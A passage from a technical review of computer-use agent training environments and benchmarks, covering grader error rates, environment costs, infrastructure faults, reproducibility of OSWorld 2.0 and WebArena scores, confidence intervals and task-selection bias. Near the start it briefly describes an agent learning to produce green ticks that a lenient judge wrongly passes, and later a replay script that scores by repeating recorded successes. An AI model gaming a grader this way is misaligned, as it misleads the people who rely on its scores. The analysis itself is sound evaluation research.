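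There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the correction itself produced the gain. For fixed error rates, the formula subtracts a constant from every reward and multiplies the result by another constant. When the system subtracts the average of a group of eight, the first constant cancels, so the correction only enlarges every advantage by the same factor. PPO doesn't use groups, but Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change makes no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation. The correction could still help in practice, for example because larger rewards act like a higher learning rate. A control run with raw rewards multiplied by the same factor would have tested this.

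The formula also can't identify which verdicts are wrong. It assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every failed attempt. If the judge wrongly passes failed attempts that show a green tick, an agent that learns to produce green ticks will raise the false positive rate during training and make the earlier estimate out of date. Re-estimating the rates during training would help, but it requires new labels from people or an oracle grader.

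In the table, even raw verdicts from a small judge improved the agent on all three benchmarks, so an imperfect reward can be good enough to train a weak agent. The results don't show whether it would also help an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time, because the judge may fail to recognise a larger share of that agent's remaining failures.

### What the environments cost

A computer-use environment often needs a whole simulated computer, whereas an environment for text problems needs little more than a program that checks an answer. In *OSGym*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running many computer-use environments. The daily cost per copy ranged from $2.10 on a machine with limited memory to $0.23 on one with enough memory for 128 copies. Copies rarely need the processor at the same moment, so running many on one machine uses the processor more efficiently.

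Each copy also needs a disk of about 24 GB. Storing 128 full disks would take 3.1 TB, but sharing unchanged data among the copies reduced this to 366 GB. With 1,024 copies running at once, the researchers collected 2,863 attempts in 121 seconds, not counting setup, for $43 in machine rental.

Computation for the model costs far more than the virtual machines. A full CUA-Gym run took about five days and used 2,000 virtual machines, along with 192 graphics processors for the smaller model or 512 for the larger one. At OSGym's prices, the virtual machines would cost between $2,300 and $21,000. The smaller model used 23,040 processor-hours and the larger one 61,440, which would cost about $69,000 and $184,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. Running three seeds would triple these costs, which helps explain why single runs are common.

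*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) further reduces the computing resources environments need by letting several attempts share one running copy of the software while keeping each attempt's data separate. Compared with standard containers, which each run their own copy, this cut memory per environment from 2,103 to 464 MiB on WebArena and from 2,654 to 837 MiB on OSWorld. The number of environments processed per second roughly doubled on WebArena and tripled on OSWorld.

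### How the infrastructure fails

Running many environments also produces faults that can look like an agent's mistakes. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *COMPUTERRL* that the original OSWorld software froze, dropped connections and lost network addresses under heavy load. It also had no built-in way to spread work over several machines, so they rebuilt it to run thousands of copies. Qin and colleagues found that running 128 virtual machines on one computer exceeded the operating system's default limits and caused failures with no error message. OSGym now raises those limits, retries failed actions up to ten times and moves a task to a new machine if the first stops responding.

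If the connection drops after the agent clicks "Send" but before the harness receives confirmation, a retry by the harness could send another $40. The grader would correctly fail the attempt, and training would penalize the agent for something the harness did.

Resets can also go wrong when attempts share software. A delayed request from one attempt might reach the database after the reset and change the next attempt's starting state. CUA-Sandbox therefore blocks new requests during a reset and waits for the old ones to finish. In a stress test designed to provoke the problem, resetting without this precaution mixed old and new state in all 100 trials, while the full procedure did so in none.

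Replacing the infrastructure can change scores even when the tasks, model and graders stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared CUA-Sandbox with the older system using four models on three benchmarks, and CUA-Sandbox had the higher average in all twelve comparisons. Most differences were small, but Muse-Glimmer-30B rose from 24.4% to 34.4% on OSWorld. The researchers treat these results as evidence that sharing software preserves performance, but a 10-point change is too large to support that, and the consistent direction suggests that something differed between the systems. One possible cause is more crashes or timeouts on the older system, which the evaluation counted as failures when retries did not resolve them.

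The gap was smaller in training, where a small model gained 3.88 points on OSWorld from reinforcement learning with CUA-Sandbox and 3.87 with standard containers. For this comparison, the researchers tested both final models on the same reference system, which removed differences in test infrastructure.

### Separating the grader from everything else

A trained agent's final score combines the effects of the starting model, the imitation data, the actions available to it, the environments, the rewards and the infrastructure. ComputerRL is unusual in reporting the score after each stage. For a model with 14 billion parameters, OSWorld scores developed as follows:

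| Stage | OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2% |
| After imitating successful attempts | 31.9% |
| After the first round of reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| After further imitation to restore variety | 41.5% |
| After the second round of reinforcement learning | 45.8% |

More than half of the total gain came from the first imitation stage, when the grader only selected examples. Further imitation addressed a common problem in long runs, where the model's attempts become so similar that comparing them yields little information.

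Changing the available actions had a comparable effect without any training. When Lai and colleagues let GPT-4o call functions inside applications as well as click and type, its score rose from 11.2% to 26.2%. Comparing ComputerRL's agent with one that uses only the screen therefore can't show which project had the better rewards.

None of these projects trained the same model on the same tasks with a more accurate and a less accurate oracle grader, so how much a given error rate lowers final performance remains unmeasured. Sumyk and Kosovan came closest, but they changed the size of the rewards rather than the verdicts. The EchoStay comparison changed the grader together with the software, the tasks and the test. The repairs in Echoverse are good evidence that faulty environments and graders produce many wrong verdicts, and the way group advantages are calculated explains how such verdicts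 mislead training.

A direct experiment would plant known faults, such as ignoring duplicate payments, in a random half of the graders, then train one model with the faulty set and another with the original. Accurate graders would then score both models on new tasks and count duplicate payments. Echoverse's reinforcement learning run used 32 graphics processors and a few hundred tasks, so many research groups could run an experiment on that scale.

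## Attempts to rerun published benchmarks

Anyone can download OSWorld or WebArena, run an agent on it and apply the grader, but two groups that publish scores on the same benchmark have often measured different things. One may have skipped tasks that would not run, replaced part of the grader or counted success differently. Chance can also move a score by several points.

### Tasks that would not run

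Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Web$hell*, tested several web agents on WebArena Verified but could not download the copy of Wikipedia that 23 of its 812 tasks need. They ran the other 789, and their own agent completed 67.9% of them. Simple bounds show how much the missing tasks matter. If an agent completes c of the n tasks it attempts, and the full benchmark has N tasks, its full score lies between

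c/N and (c + N − n)/N

The lower bound assumes that the agent would fail every missing task, and the upper bound that it would complete them all. Here c is about 536, so the full score would be between 66.0% and 68.8%. The omission makes little difference, and the other agents in the study attempted the same 789 tasks.

The omission is much larger in the experiment with the blind replay script. D'Oro and colleagues ran only 96 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks, and left out 105:

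| Tasks left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| 40 that call outside services, such as maps and stock prices | The researchers had no credentials for these services |
| 41 in the social network Mastodon | The app's server was unstable on the researchers' virtual machines |
| 16 in the team chat program Mattermost | The same |
| 8 in a shopping app | They failed with the same error in every run of every model |

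Only the last eight look like faults in the benchmark itself. A group with the right accounts and a different server set-up might be able to run the other 97. Gemini 3 Pro completed 32.7% of the 96 tasks, so its score on all 201 could be anywhere from 15.6% to 67.9%. The comparison between the script and the model stands because they faced the same tasks, but nobody can use the 32.7% to check a score for the whole benchmark. The 96 tasks are also unrepresentative, because none of them needs outside services.

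Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks use Google Drive, and they can fail during setup when the test machine's network address changes. Xie and colleagues officially allow evaluators either to configure these tasks by hand or to leave them out, and ask them to state which they did. An agent that completes 300 of the remaining 361 tasks scores 83.1%. On all 369, it would score between 81.3% and 83.5%, so including the eight tasks can lower its score by almost two points.

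### Replacement graders

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) graded text answers by exact match, by checking for required phrases, or with a fixed version of GPT-4. According to *Surfer 2*, H Company, which built the agent of that name, replaced the exact-match and phrase checks with a majority vote of five separate calls to GPT-4.1. It kept the checks on page addresses and page contents, so the change affects the text checks in up to 221 tasks (27% of the benchmark). H Company also corrected 71 tasks by hand.

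Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with the task corrections and 67.4% without them, a difference of 2.2 points, or about 18 tasks. Both scores come from the five judges, and H Company gives no score from the original grader, so the effect of the judges is unknown. The company says 67.4% still beats the previous best result, but that comparison is unreliable if the earlier agents had to pass the stricter text matching.

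The new judges could raise a score by accepting correct answers in different words, or lower it by rejecting wrong answers that happen to contain the required phrase. H Company puts the error rate of model-based evaluation at 5% to 10%. On 221 tasks, that would mean 11 to 22 wrong verdicts, or 1.4 to 2.7 points of the total score if all the errors were in the same direction. Applying the original grader to the stored answers would show whether the new judges raised or lowered the score, without running the agent again.

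Surfer 2 scored 97.1% on a modified version of WebVoyager. H Company ran 590 of the 643 tasks, switched tasks that depend on Google to Bing, and replaced the single GPT-4V judge with a majority vote of three GPT-4o calls on the last five screenshots. Each change has a sensible reason, such as avoiding blocked pages or outdated tasks, but together they make it impossible to tell how much of any difference from an older score is due to the agent.

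A grader can also score differently, even if its design stays the same, when the model it uses is replaced. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, follows WebArena's protocol but uses GPT-4o to compare meanings. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges some results and also plays a simulated user who answers the agent's questions. Substituting another model there may change both what the agent learns during the task and how the grader scores the result.

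### Two percentages for one benchmark

When OSWorld 2.0 was released in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. In mid-July, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, a collection of official results, still listed the 20.6% result first.

Six weeks later, Cross (2026) reported much higher numbers in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*: a "success rate" of 73% for Simular's agent Sai, 70.57% for Claude Opus 5, and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross took this to mean that Sai could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human help.

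On the official *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, which the data company Snorkel AI hosts, GPT-5.6 Sol has a binary score of 27.34% and a partial score of 62.72%. Cross's figure for Sol is within 0.2 points of the partial score and 35 points above the binary one, and the one for Opus 5 is also far above any of that model's binary scores. The headline therefore almost certainly uses partial scores and should be compared with the June figure of 54.8%.

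The same reasoning applies to a later figure. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Sol's result is again close to its partial score. It is also three points above the August figure that Cross attributes to OpenAI, so the two figures may come from different set-ups.

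| OSWorld 2.0 result | Binary | Partial | Harness and limit | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June | 20.6% | 54.8% | Several actions per step, 500 steps | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 5, leaderboard | 44.33% | 77.67% | Several actions per step, 500 steps | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaderboard | 27.34% | 62.72% | Several actions per step, 500 steps | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August article | – | 62.57% (inferred) | Not stated | OpenAI |
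| Claude Opus 5, August article | – | 70.57% (inferred) | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Sai, August article | – | 73% (inferred) | Simular's agent, limit not stated | Probably Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra, announcement | – | 72.6% (inferred) | Simulated response times | OpenAI |

Readers can't convert between partial scores and completion rates. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with one action per step had almost the same partial score, 49.5% and 49.3%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 18.5%.

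The current record should also be read with caution, because the leaderboard has a second row for Claude Opus 5 with the same effort level and approach, listing 31.43% binary and 68.31% partial. Each of the model's five effort levels appears twice, with nothing to distinguish the two rows.

The 44.33% score also cannot come from a single attempt at each of 108 tasks, because 47 successes would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%. With 108 or fewer tasks, only 43/97 rounds to 44.33%. Most likely, 11 tasks produced no valid result and were excluded, although an average over many runs could give the same figure. If 11 tasks are missing, the score on all 108 lies between 39.8% and 50.0%, still about twice the June record. The June figure has a similar but smaller discrepancy, since 22 successes out of 108 would give 20.4%.

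Another way to change the metric is to count a task as completed if any of several attempts succeeds. H Company states that Surfer 2 exceeds human performance "with multiple attempts". On WebArena, Surfer 2 completed 69.6% of the tasks in a single attempt and 84.9% in at least one of ten attempts, while people completed 78.24% in the test by Zhou and colleagues.

### Harnesses and step limits

A different harness can raise a score without any change to the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) divides the work among a manager that records progress, an executor that operates the computer and an auditor that checks each claimed result. With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 from 2.8% to 8.3% and the partial score from 21.5% to 35.2%. The agent used 3.6 times as many output tokens and had a different kind of budget, with up to 25 rounds and up to 30 minutes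 per round for the executor. The lower figures are XLANG Lab's published results, so other differences between the two groups' systems may also have contributed to the gain.

In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 35.3% of a 34-task subset of the 108 tasks. An older model, taking one action per step, had completed 7 of the same 34 tasks, or 20.6%. The 20.6% matches the June record only by coincidence. The older configuration completed 13.9% of the full benchmark, so the 34 tasks were easier than average.

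A benchmark that limits steps needs to define what counts as a step. Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions in 103 steps when it could issue several actions per step, whereas Opus 4.7, with one action per step, took 318 steps for 318 actions. The ranking of agents can also depend on the limit. With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 4.6%. With 500 steps, GPT-5.5 remained at 13% and Opus 4.7 reached 13.9%.

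### Scores on OSWorld-Verified and for the newest models

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official table as of August 7. Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads the full board with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in the category for models that work without code or the accessibility tree, in one run with a limit of 100 steps. The full board also admits agents that write code, which H Company argues lets them bypass the interface, so the four-point gap does not cleanly compare the models. The table lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for Fable 5's score, but a single run cannot show how much scores vary between runs.

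Xie and colleagues count a score on this leaderboard as "verified" if they ran the evaluation themselves or if an institution they trust sent them recordings and monitoring data.

The OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the August table for OSWorld-Verified predates both models. Snorkel AI lists their pass rates on Agents' Last Exam V1.1 as 47.5% and 46.9%, but that is a different computer-use benchmark, so these figures cannot substitute for OSWorld scores.

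### How much is chance

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that people might give an agent. If its tasks were independent draws from a large pool, the usual 95% interval for a success rate p̂ on n tasks would be

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For a score of 83% on OSWorld's 361 tasks, the second term is 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/361) = 0.039, or about 4 percentage points. For a score of 20.6% on 108 tasks, it is 0.076, or about 8 percentage points.

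This formula, called the Wald interval, breaks down with few attempts or extreme rates. An agent that succeeds three times out of three gets an interval from 100% to 100%, because the formula calculates the spread from the observed rate. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate p that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning that p̂ and p differ by at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

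[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 attempts | 100–100% | 43.9–100% |
| 20.6% of 108 tasks | 13.0–28.2% | 14.0–29.2% |
| 43 of 97 tasks | 34.4–54.2% | 34.8–54.2% |
| 83% of 361 tasks | 79.1–86.9% | 78.8–86.5% |

The choice of confidence interval formula matters a great deal when there are only a few attempts at one configuration, but hardly at all for a whole benchmark. In a simulation by D'Oro and colleagues with three attempts per configuration, the Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval did so about 95% of the time.

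The intervals for the June record and for Claude Opus 5's 43 of 97 do not overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the improvement. When two agents attempt the same tasks, a more sensitive test counts the tasks that only one of them completed. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed three tasks with the ordinary harness and nine with the new one. If it kept all three and added six, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. If it lost one and gained seven, the probability is 7%. The binary results alone therefore only suggest that the new harness helps, but the large rise in the partial score supports that conclusion.

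### Resampling tasks, configurations and attempts

Repeated attempts at the same task make the confidence interval harder to calculate. DigiWorld, the benchmark whose data and appearance vary, has 387 tasks with 20 attempts each, or 7,740 results. If those results were all independent, a score of 45.7% would have an interval of ±1.1 points. If all 20 attempts at a task ended the same way, there would be 387 independent results and the interval would be ±5.0 points. The actual data are closer to the second case, because an agent usually either always succeeds or always fails in a given configuration.

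D'Oro and colleagues handle this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recalculating the score on resampled data:

1. Within each app, draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, resample the configurations (the data, theme and starting screen) in the same way.
3. For each configuration, resample the attempts.
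4. Average the results within each app, then across apps.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The apps themselves stay fixed because the developers chose them deliberately. In the May 2026 simulation, the researchers knew the true score and counted how often each version's interval contained it:

| What the bootstrap resamples | Intervals that contain the true score |
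|---|---|
| Attempts | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and tasks | 95% |

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, so the first two methods greatly understate the uncertainty. The exact percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, but resampling only the attempts also understated the uncertainty in a second set of simulations, where its intervals contained the true value 60% or 86% of the time. Full resampling reached 100% in that set, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

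OSWorld has one configuration per task and often one attempt, so only the tasks can be resampled, and the resulting interval is close to the one from the simple formula. That interval describes how the agent might do on other tasks of the same kind. Checking whether a second run on the same 361 tasks would give the same score requires repeated runs, which are expensive. One run of Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 costs roughly $7,800, at about $72 per task. Neither kind of interval accounts for missing tasks or a changed grader.

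### What a report must state

The table lists the minimum that another group needs to rerun a score, with the details that *OSWorld 2.0* gives for its June record.

| Required information | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark release | OSWorld 2.0, version 2026.06.24 |
| Tasks run, with the reason for each omission and the treatment of errors | 108 tasks, although 20.6% does not match a whole number of them |
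| Grader, including any changes and the models it uses | The release's own checks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and simulated user |
| Metric | 20.6% binary completion, 54.8% partial score |
| Model and reasoning effort | Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort |
| What the agent can see and do | Screenshots, and Anthropic's computer-use tool with several actions per step |
| Limits | 500 steps, 16,000 output tokens per generation |
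| Attempts per task, and how the score combines them | Apparently one |
| Who ran the test, and on what system | XLANG Lab, on Amazon's cloud servers |

Such a list can contain small errors. XLANG Lab's paper reports that Qwen 3.7-Plus ran with its reasoning mode off, but the leaderboard labels what appears to be the same result "thinking".

Publishing the verdict and partial score for every task would solve several of these problems. For OSWorld 2.0, this would be a table with 108 rows. Other groups could then see which tasks dropped out, recalculate the score on the tasks they managed to run, switch between the two metrics and compare two agents task by task.

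## Environments and training systems that are not released

Anyone can download the OSWorld and WebArena tasks and read their graders. The developers of a proprietary environment withhold some or all of its software, tasks, data and grader, so outsiders have to trust the parts of a published result that depend on what was withheld.

### What developers have released

The table below covers eight research projects and two commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Seven of the projects appear in earlier sections. The eighth is *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), in which AI agents turned 200 applications into environments with more than 10,000 tasks, and a small model learned from successful attempts at those tasks. Anthropic publishes a long report, called a system card, with each model. Its *System Card* (2026) from July covers Opus 5, and the one from September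 covers Fable 5.1.

"Yes" means the developers say they have released the item or link to it. "Implied" means they do not name the item, but what they released would not work without it. "Not stated" means they do not mention it when describing the release. A dash means the project trained no model. For the Claude models, the first four columns describe OSWorld 2.0, the public benchmark on which both have scores, not the environments in which Anthropic trained them.

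| Project | Software | Tasks | Seed data | Graders | Trajectories | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Implied | Implied | Yes | – | – |
| REAL | Hosted by the developers | Yes | Hosted with the sites | Yes | Not stated | – | – |
| CUA-Gym | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Promised |
| Gym-Anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied | Not stated | Yes ("all code") | Not stated |
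| OpenComputer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | – | – |
| DigiWorld | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | – | – |
| Echoverse | 4 of 12 environments | Test tasks for those 4 | For those 4 | For those 4 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| NorthCUA | Harness | Not stated | Not stated | General judge implied | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, three models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public benchmark | Public benchmark | Public benchmark | Public benchmark | Not established | No | No |
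| Claude Fable 5.1 | Public benchmark | Modified | Public benchmark | Modified | Not established | No | No |

Among the projects that trained a model, only NorthCUA lists the weights in its release. The release list in *NorthCUA Technical Report* does not include the tasks, the recorded attempts or the reinforcement learning code. Outsiders can run four of Echoverse's environments, but the project has not released a trained model.

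The DigiWorld paper argues for stricter evaluation, but it has no link to code or data and does not mention releasing either. Researchers outside Meta, where D'Oro and colleagues work, can repeat their blind-replay experiment on OSWorld but cannot confirm that the script's score falls to 6.9% on DigiWorld or that the benchmark has 3.2 million valid configurations.

Companies that report scores on the same public benchmark may have run different tests. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark scores, warns that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in their tasks and grading. It adds that OpenAI's scores on the August release cover only an offline subset, and that Anthropic says it modified the tasks and grading for Fable 5.1. "OSWorld 2.0" therefore refers to at least four different tests. A score that appears on several sites may also come from a single measurement. For example,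 Epoch AI takes its OSWorld 2.0 results from the public leaderboard.

### Three kinds of reproduction

To reproduce a score, an outsider must test the same agent on the same tasks with the same grader. This requires the software, tasks, seed data, grader and harness, plus access to the model. Access to a commercial model lasts only as long as the company offers that version. Anthropic also sells one model in two forms with different safeguards, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so a rerun has to use the form that was originally tested.

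Repeating the training requires much more: the starting model, the training tasks and their graders, any recorded attempts that the model imitated, the code and the settings. CUA-Gym comes fairly close to providing all of these. An outsider would still need to know which 10,858 of the 32,112 tasks Wang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, and would have to collect new successful attempts by Claude to replace the original 3,578. This would test whether the method works, even if the results could not match the original figures exactly. Few groups could afford it, because the graphics processors alone would cost roughly $69,000 for the smaller model.

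An outsider can also test the claim elsewhere, by trying the trained agent on tasks that its developers did not choose. This requires only the weights or paid access, so it is possible even when everything about the training is secret. The OpenComputer leaderboard of Wei and colleagues lists several agents next to their scores on OSWorld-Verified:

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|
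| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% |

Every agent scores lower on OpenComputer than on OSWorld-Verified, as one would expect if its tasks are harder, but the change in ranking is more informative. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a specialised computer-use model, leads the similarly sized Qwen-3.5-9B by 10.5 points on OSWorld-Verified but trails it by 2.1 points on OpenComputer. Wei and colleagues suspect that the open models generalise poorly beyond the older benchmark. A harness that suits some agents better than others could have the same effect, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

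### What outsiders cannot check

**Grader errors.** Outsiders can't estimate how often a grader is wrong without access to the grader or the end states. Dong and colleagues reviewed attempts that public graders had marked as failures and found that about a tenth had been marked wrongly, and there is no obvious reason to expect private graders to do better. A developer's description of a private grader can also be mistaken. In a June 2026 correction to the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described a grading change for its internal version of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the runs behind the published scores did not yet include that change. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. An outsider who had only the internal version's score could hardly have discovered the mistake.

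Pandya and colleagues report that a small model succeeds on 67.1% of tasks in their private environments. That figure means little by itself, because the tasks could be trivial or very hard. They also report that GPT-5.4 scores 80.7% in the same environments, which lets readers compare the small model with a familiar one but doesn't show whether either could do the job outside the test.

**Overlap between training and test tasks.** CUA-Gym's tasks are public, so anyone can search them for near-copies of OSWorld tasks. The same check is possible for Gym-Anything, where an expensive model wrote a few seed tasks per application and a cheaper one wrote variations on them. If variations on one seed ended up in both the training and test sets, the test would be easier than it looks. NorthCUA also creates training tasks by adapting existing requests, starting states and graders together, but its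 release does not mention those tasks, so outsiders have no list to search.

**The cause of a gain.** Echoverse's tests on live websites show how much the backend can matter. Pandya and colleagues ran both the base model and the trained model with and without the browser service that avoids most blocks:

| Benchmark and browser | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, without the service | 50.9% | 55.6% | 4.7 points |
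| WebVoyager, with the service | 66.5% | 71.5% | 5.0 points |
| Online-Mind2Web, without the service | 29.5% | 37.2% | 7.7 points |
| Online-Mind2Web, with the service | 40.5% | 43.4% | 2.9 points |

On WebVoyager, the browser service raised the base model's score by 15.6 points, about three times as much as the training did. On Online-Mind2Web, the service reduced the apparent benefit of training by more than half. The trained model may have learned to cope with blocked pages, or the sites may have blocked fewer of its attempts. An outsider would need the trained model or recordings of the runs to find out which. The cause of the gain on Echoverse's repaired lodging site is even harder to identify, because the software, tasks and grader changed along with the model.

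Outsiders usually see only a commercial model's final score. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as better at computer use than Opus 4.8. Paying users can test that claim on their own tasks, but they cannot tell whether any improvement came from better environments, more computation or a different starting model.

### The market for environments

Some AI developers buy environments from outside companies. Turing's *Building Production-Grade Web Environments for Computer-Use Agent RL Training* describes an order from an unnamed client for imitation food-delivery and retail websites with more than 500 tasks. The food-delivery site has over 600 restaurants, with menus, pictures and reviews. Each task's grader calculates the expected result from the current stock and prices, so a price change should not break it. Some tasks also use a model judge for partial credit.

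Turing reports how hard the tasks were for a leading agent, but gives no error rate for the graders and no result for an agent trained in the environments. A prospective buyer can see samples after signing a non-disclosure agreement.

Cua, another supplier, advertises more than 4,000 environments and 400,000 tasks. The minimum counts for the six categories in its public catalogue add up to 480, so the 4,000 figure may include many variations of the same applications. Most of the software it names is open source, such as LibreOffice, Blender and the business program Odoo. Cua offers a sample of five environments and provides detailed task specifications while discussing an order with a customer.

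Browser Use, a company whose software lets AI agents operate a browser, draws its tasks from customers' requests. *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* (Yue) describes reducing several hundred million submissions to about ten million distinct tasks, of which the company sampled about 1%. Filters kept 13% of the sample as suitable, 93% of those after a check for personal data, and a little over 40% of the remainder after test runs for feasibility and difficulty. These shares imply nearly 5,000 tasks before the last quality checks. The company has published 200 tasks with their rubrics.

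Turing can check the true state of its imitation shops, but Yue argues that copied websites leave out what makes the live web hard. Browser Use can't read the databases behind live websites, so it relies on model judges with detailed rubrics.

All these figures come from vendors, and none of the three descriptions gives a price. Companies in this market also support open work. For example, *OSWorld 2.0* received a grant from Snorkel AI, which hosts its leaderboard.

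### When "hard" is partly luck

Turing's client wanted tasks that would remain difficult for leading agents. Turing therefore ran an agent ten times on every task and labelled the task hard if it had fewer than two successes. It aimed for half the tasks to be hard, and revised or replaced those that proved too easy. (Turing calls the number of successes "Pass@10", which is not the usual meaning of pass@k.)

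Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If an agent's true success rate on a task is p and the attempts are independent, the task gets the "hard" label with probability

P(hard) = (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹

The first term is the probability of no successes, and the second is the probability of exactly one. For a task with a true success rate of 30%, the terms are 0.028 and 0.121, which sum to 0.149.

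| True success rate | Probability of the "hard" label |
|---|---|
| 5% | 91% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% |

The errors add up across a large collection. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, with 200 each at true success rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, about 179 would be labelled hard, including 30 with a true rate of 30% and two with a true rate of 50%. The agent would have succeeded in 5.8% of its attempts at these 179 tasks during selection, but would succeed in 13.8% if it tried them again.

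A new model of the same ability would therefore seem to have improved by 8 points. This is regression to the mean, in which tasks that landed in the hard group partly through bad luck get higher scores the next time. The usual remedy is to rerun the old model on the chosen tasks and compare the new model only with that second result.

Repeated revision makes the problem worse. Suppose an author tests a task in up to three rounds, and the changes between rounds don't affect its difficulty. A task with a true success rate of 30% then has a 38% chance of being labeled "hard" at least once. If the author stops as soon as the task looks hard, there is no later round to correct the mistake.

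Selecting tasks because one particular model fails them also biases the comparison against that model, and fresh attempts do not remove this bias. Suppose models A and B each always complete half the tasks in a pool and always fail the other half, and which tasks A fails is unrelated to which tasks B fails. If a supplier keeps only the tasks that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally good on the full pool.

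Browser Use's task selection could bias comparisons between models. Yue screened tasks with up to eight attempts by MiniMax M3 and removed those that proved too easy. Yue then gave the tasks MiniMax M3 never completed to Claude Opus 4.8, and added the roughly one third that Opus completed to the pool. A comparison on these tasks would probably understate MiniMax M3's performance on customers' requests in general and overstate Opus 4.8's.

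Selecting hard tasks also raises the proportion with broken graders. If 30 of the 1,000 tasks in the hypothetical pool had graders that rejected everything, all 30 would be labelled hard. They would make up about 15% of the hard tasks, compared with 3% of the full pool. Sending hard tasks to a stronger agent, as Yue does, helps to distinguish difficult tasks from impossible ones, but a broken grader would reject the stronger agent's work too.

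Selecting tasks for a particular model, as Pandya and colleagues did, is sensible in training. The resulting bias becomes a problem when a developer uses the same tasks to measure progress or compare models.

### Reasons for keeping environments private

Secrecy can stop developers from training on the test, intentionally or not. The blind replay script shows how well an agent can score on a static benchmark by repeating recorded successes, and *OSWorld 2.0* publishes recorded attempts together with its tasks. Gym-Anything's grader uses facts in the setup scripts, such as the correct location of a tumour in a medical image. The agent does not see these facts during the test, but training a model on the published scripts would give it some of the answers.

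This is a good reason to keep test tasks and answers private, at least for a while. It is a weaker reason to withhold the software, and a developer could release training tasks without revealing the test. Under DigiWorld's design, its developers could even publish the code and keep only the random choice of test configurations secret until after a test. Testing a commercial model also exposes the instructions and screenshots to the model's developer, because they pass through its servers. A contract can forbid the model's developer to train on them, but outsiders can't check that it complies.

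Licences are an obstacle for some software. Aggarwal and colleagues started with about 16,600 applications and found only about 3,400 that were free, had a graphical interface, and could run without an online account or special hardware. For the rest, they looked for similar programs that met these conditions. An open benchmark may therefore be a poor measure of how well agents use expensive professional software. But even when a licence forbids copying a program, a developer may still be able to publish the tasks, setup scripts and graders written for it.

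Copied website designs raise a different legal question. Garg and colleagues built imitations of Airbnb, Amazon and nine other services. They argue that this is fair use, an exception to copyright, partly because the work is academic and non-commercial and does not replace the original sites. A company that sells a copied shopping site to AI developers could not argue as easily that its use is non-commercial. CUA-Gym's public applications use generic names and colours, which reduces the resemblance without changing what the agent has to do.

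Tasks that come from real users can contain personal data. Browser Use replaces names and contact details with those of an invented person and discards tasks when replacement isn't enough. In its sample, 88.4% of suitable tasks needed no change, 4.4% needed details replaced, and the company discarded or held back the other 7.2%. This suggests that personal data prevents the release of only a minority of the tasks, though customers may object to publication for other reasons.

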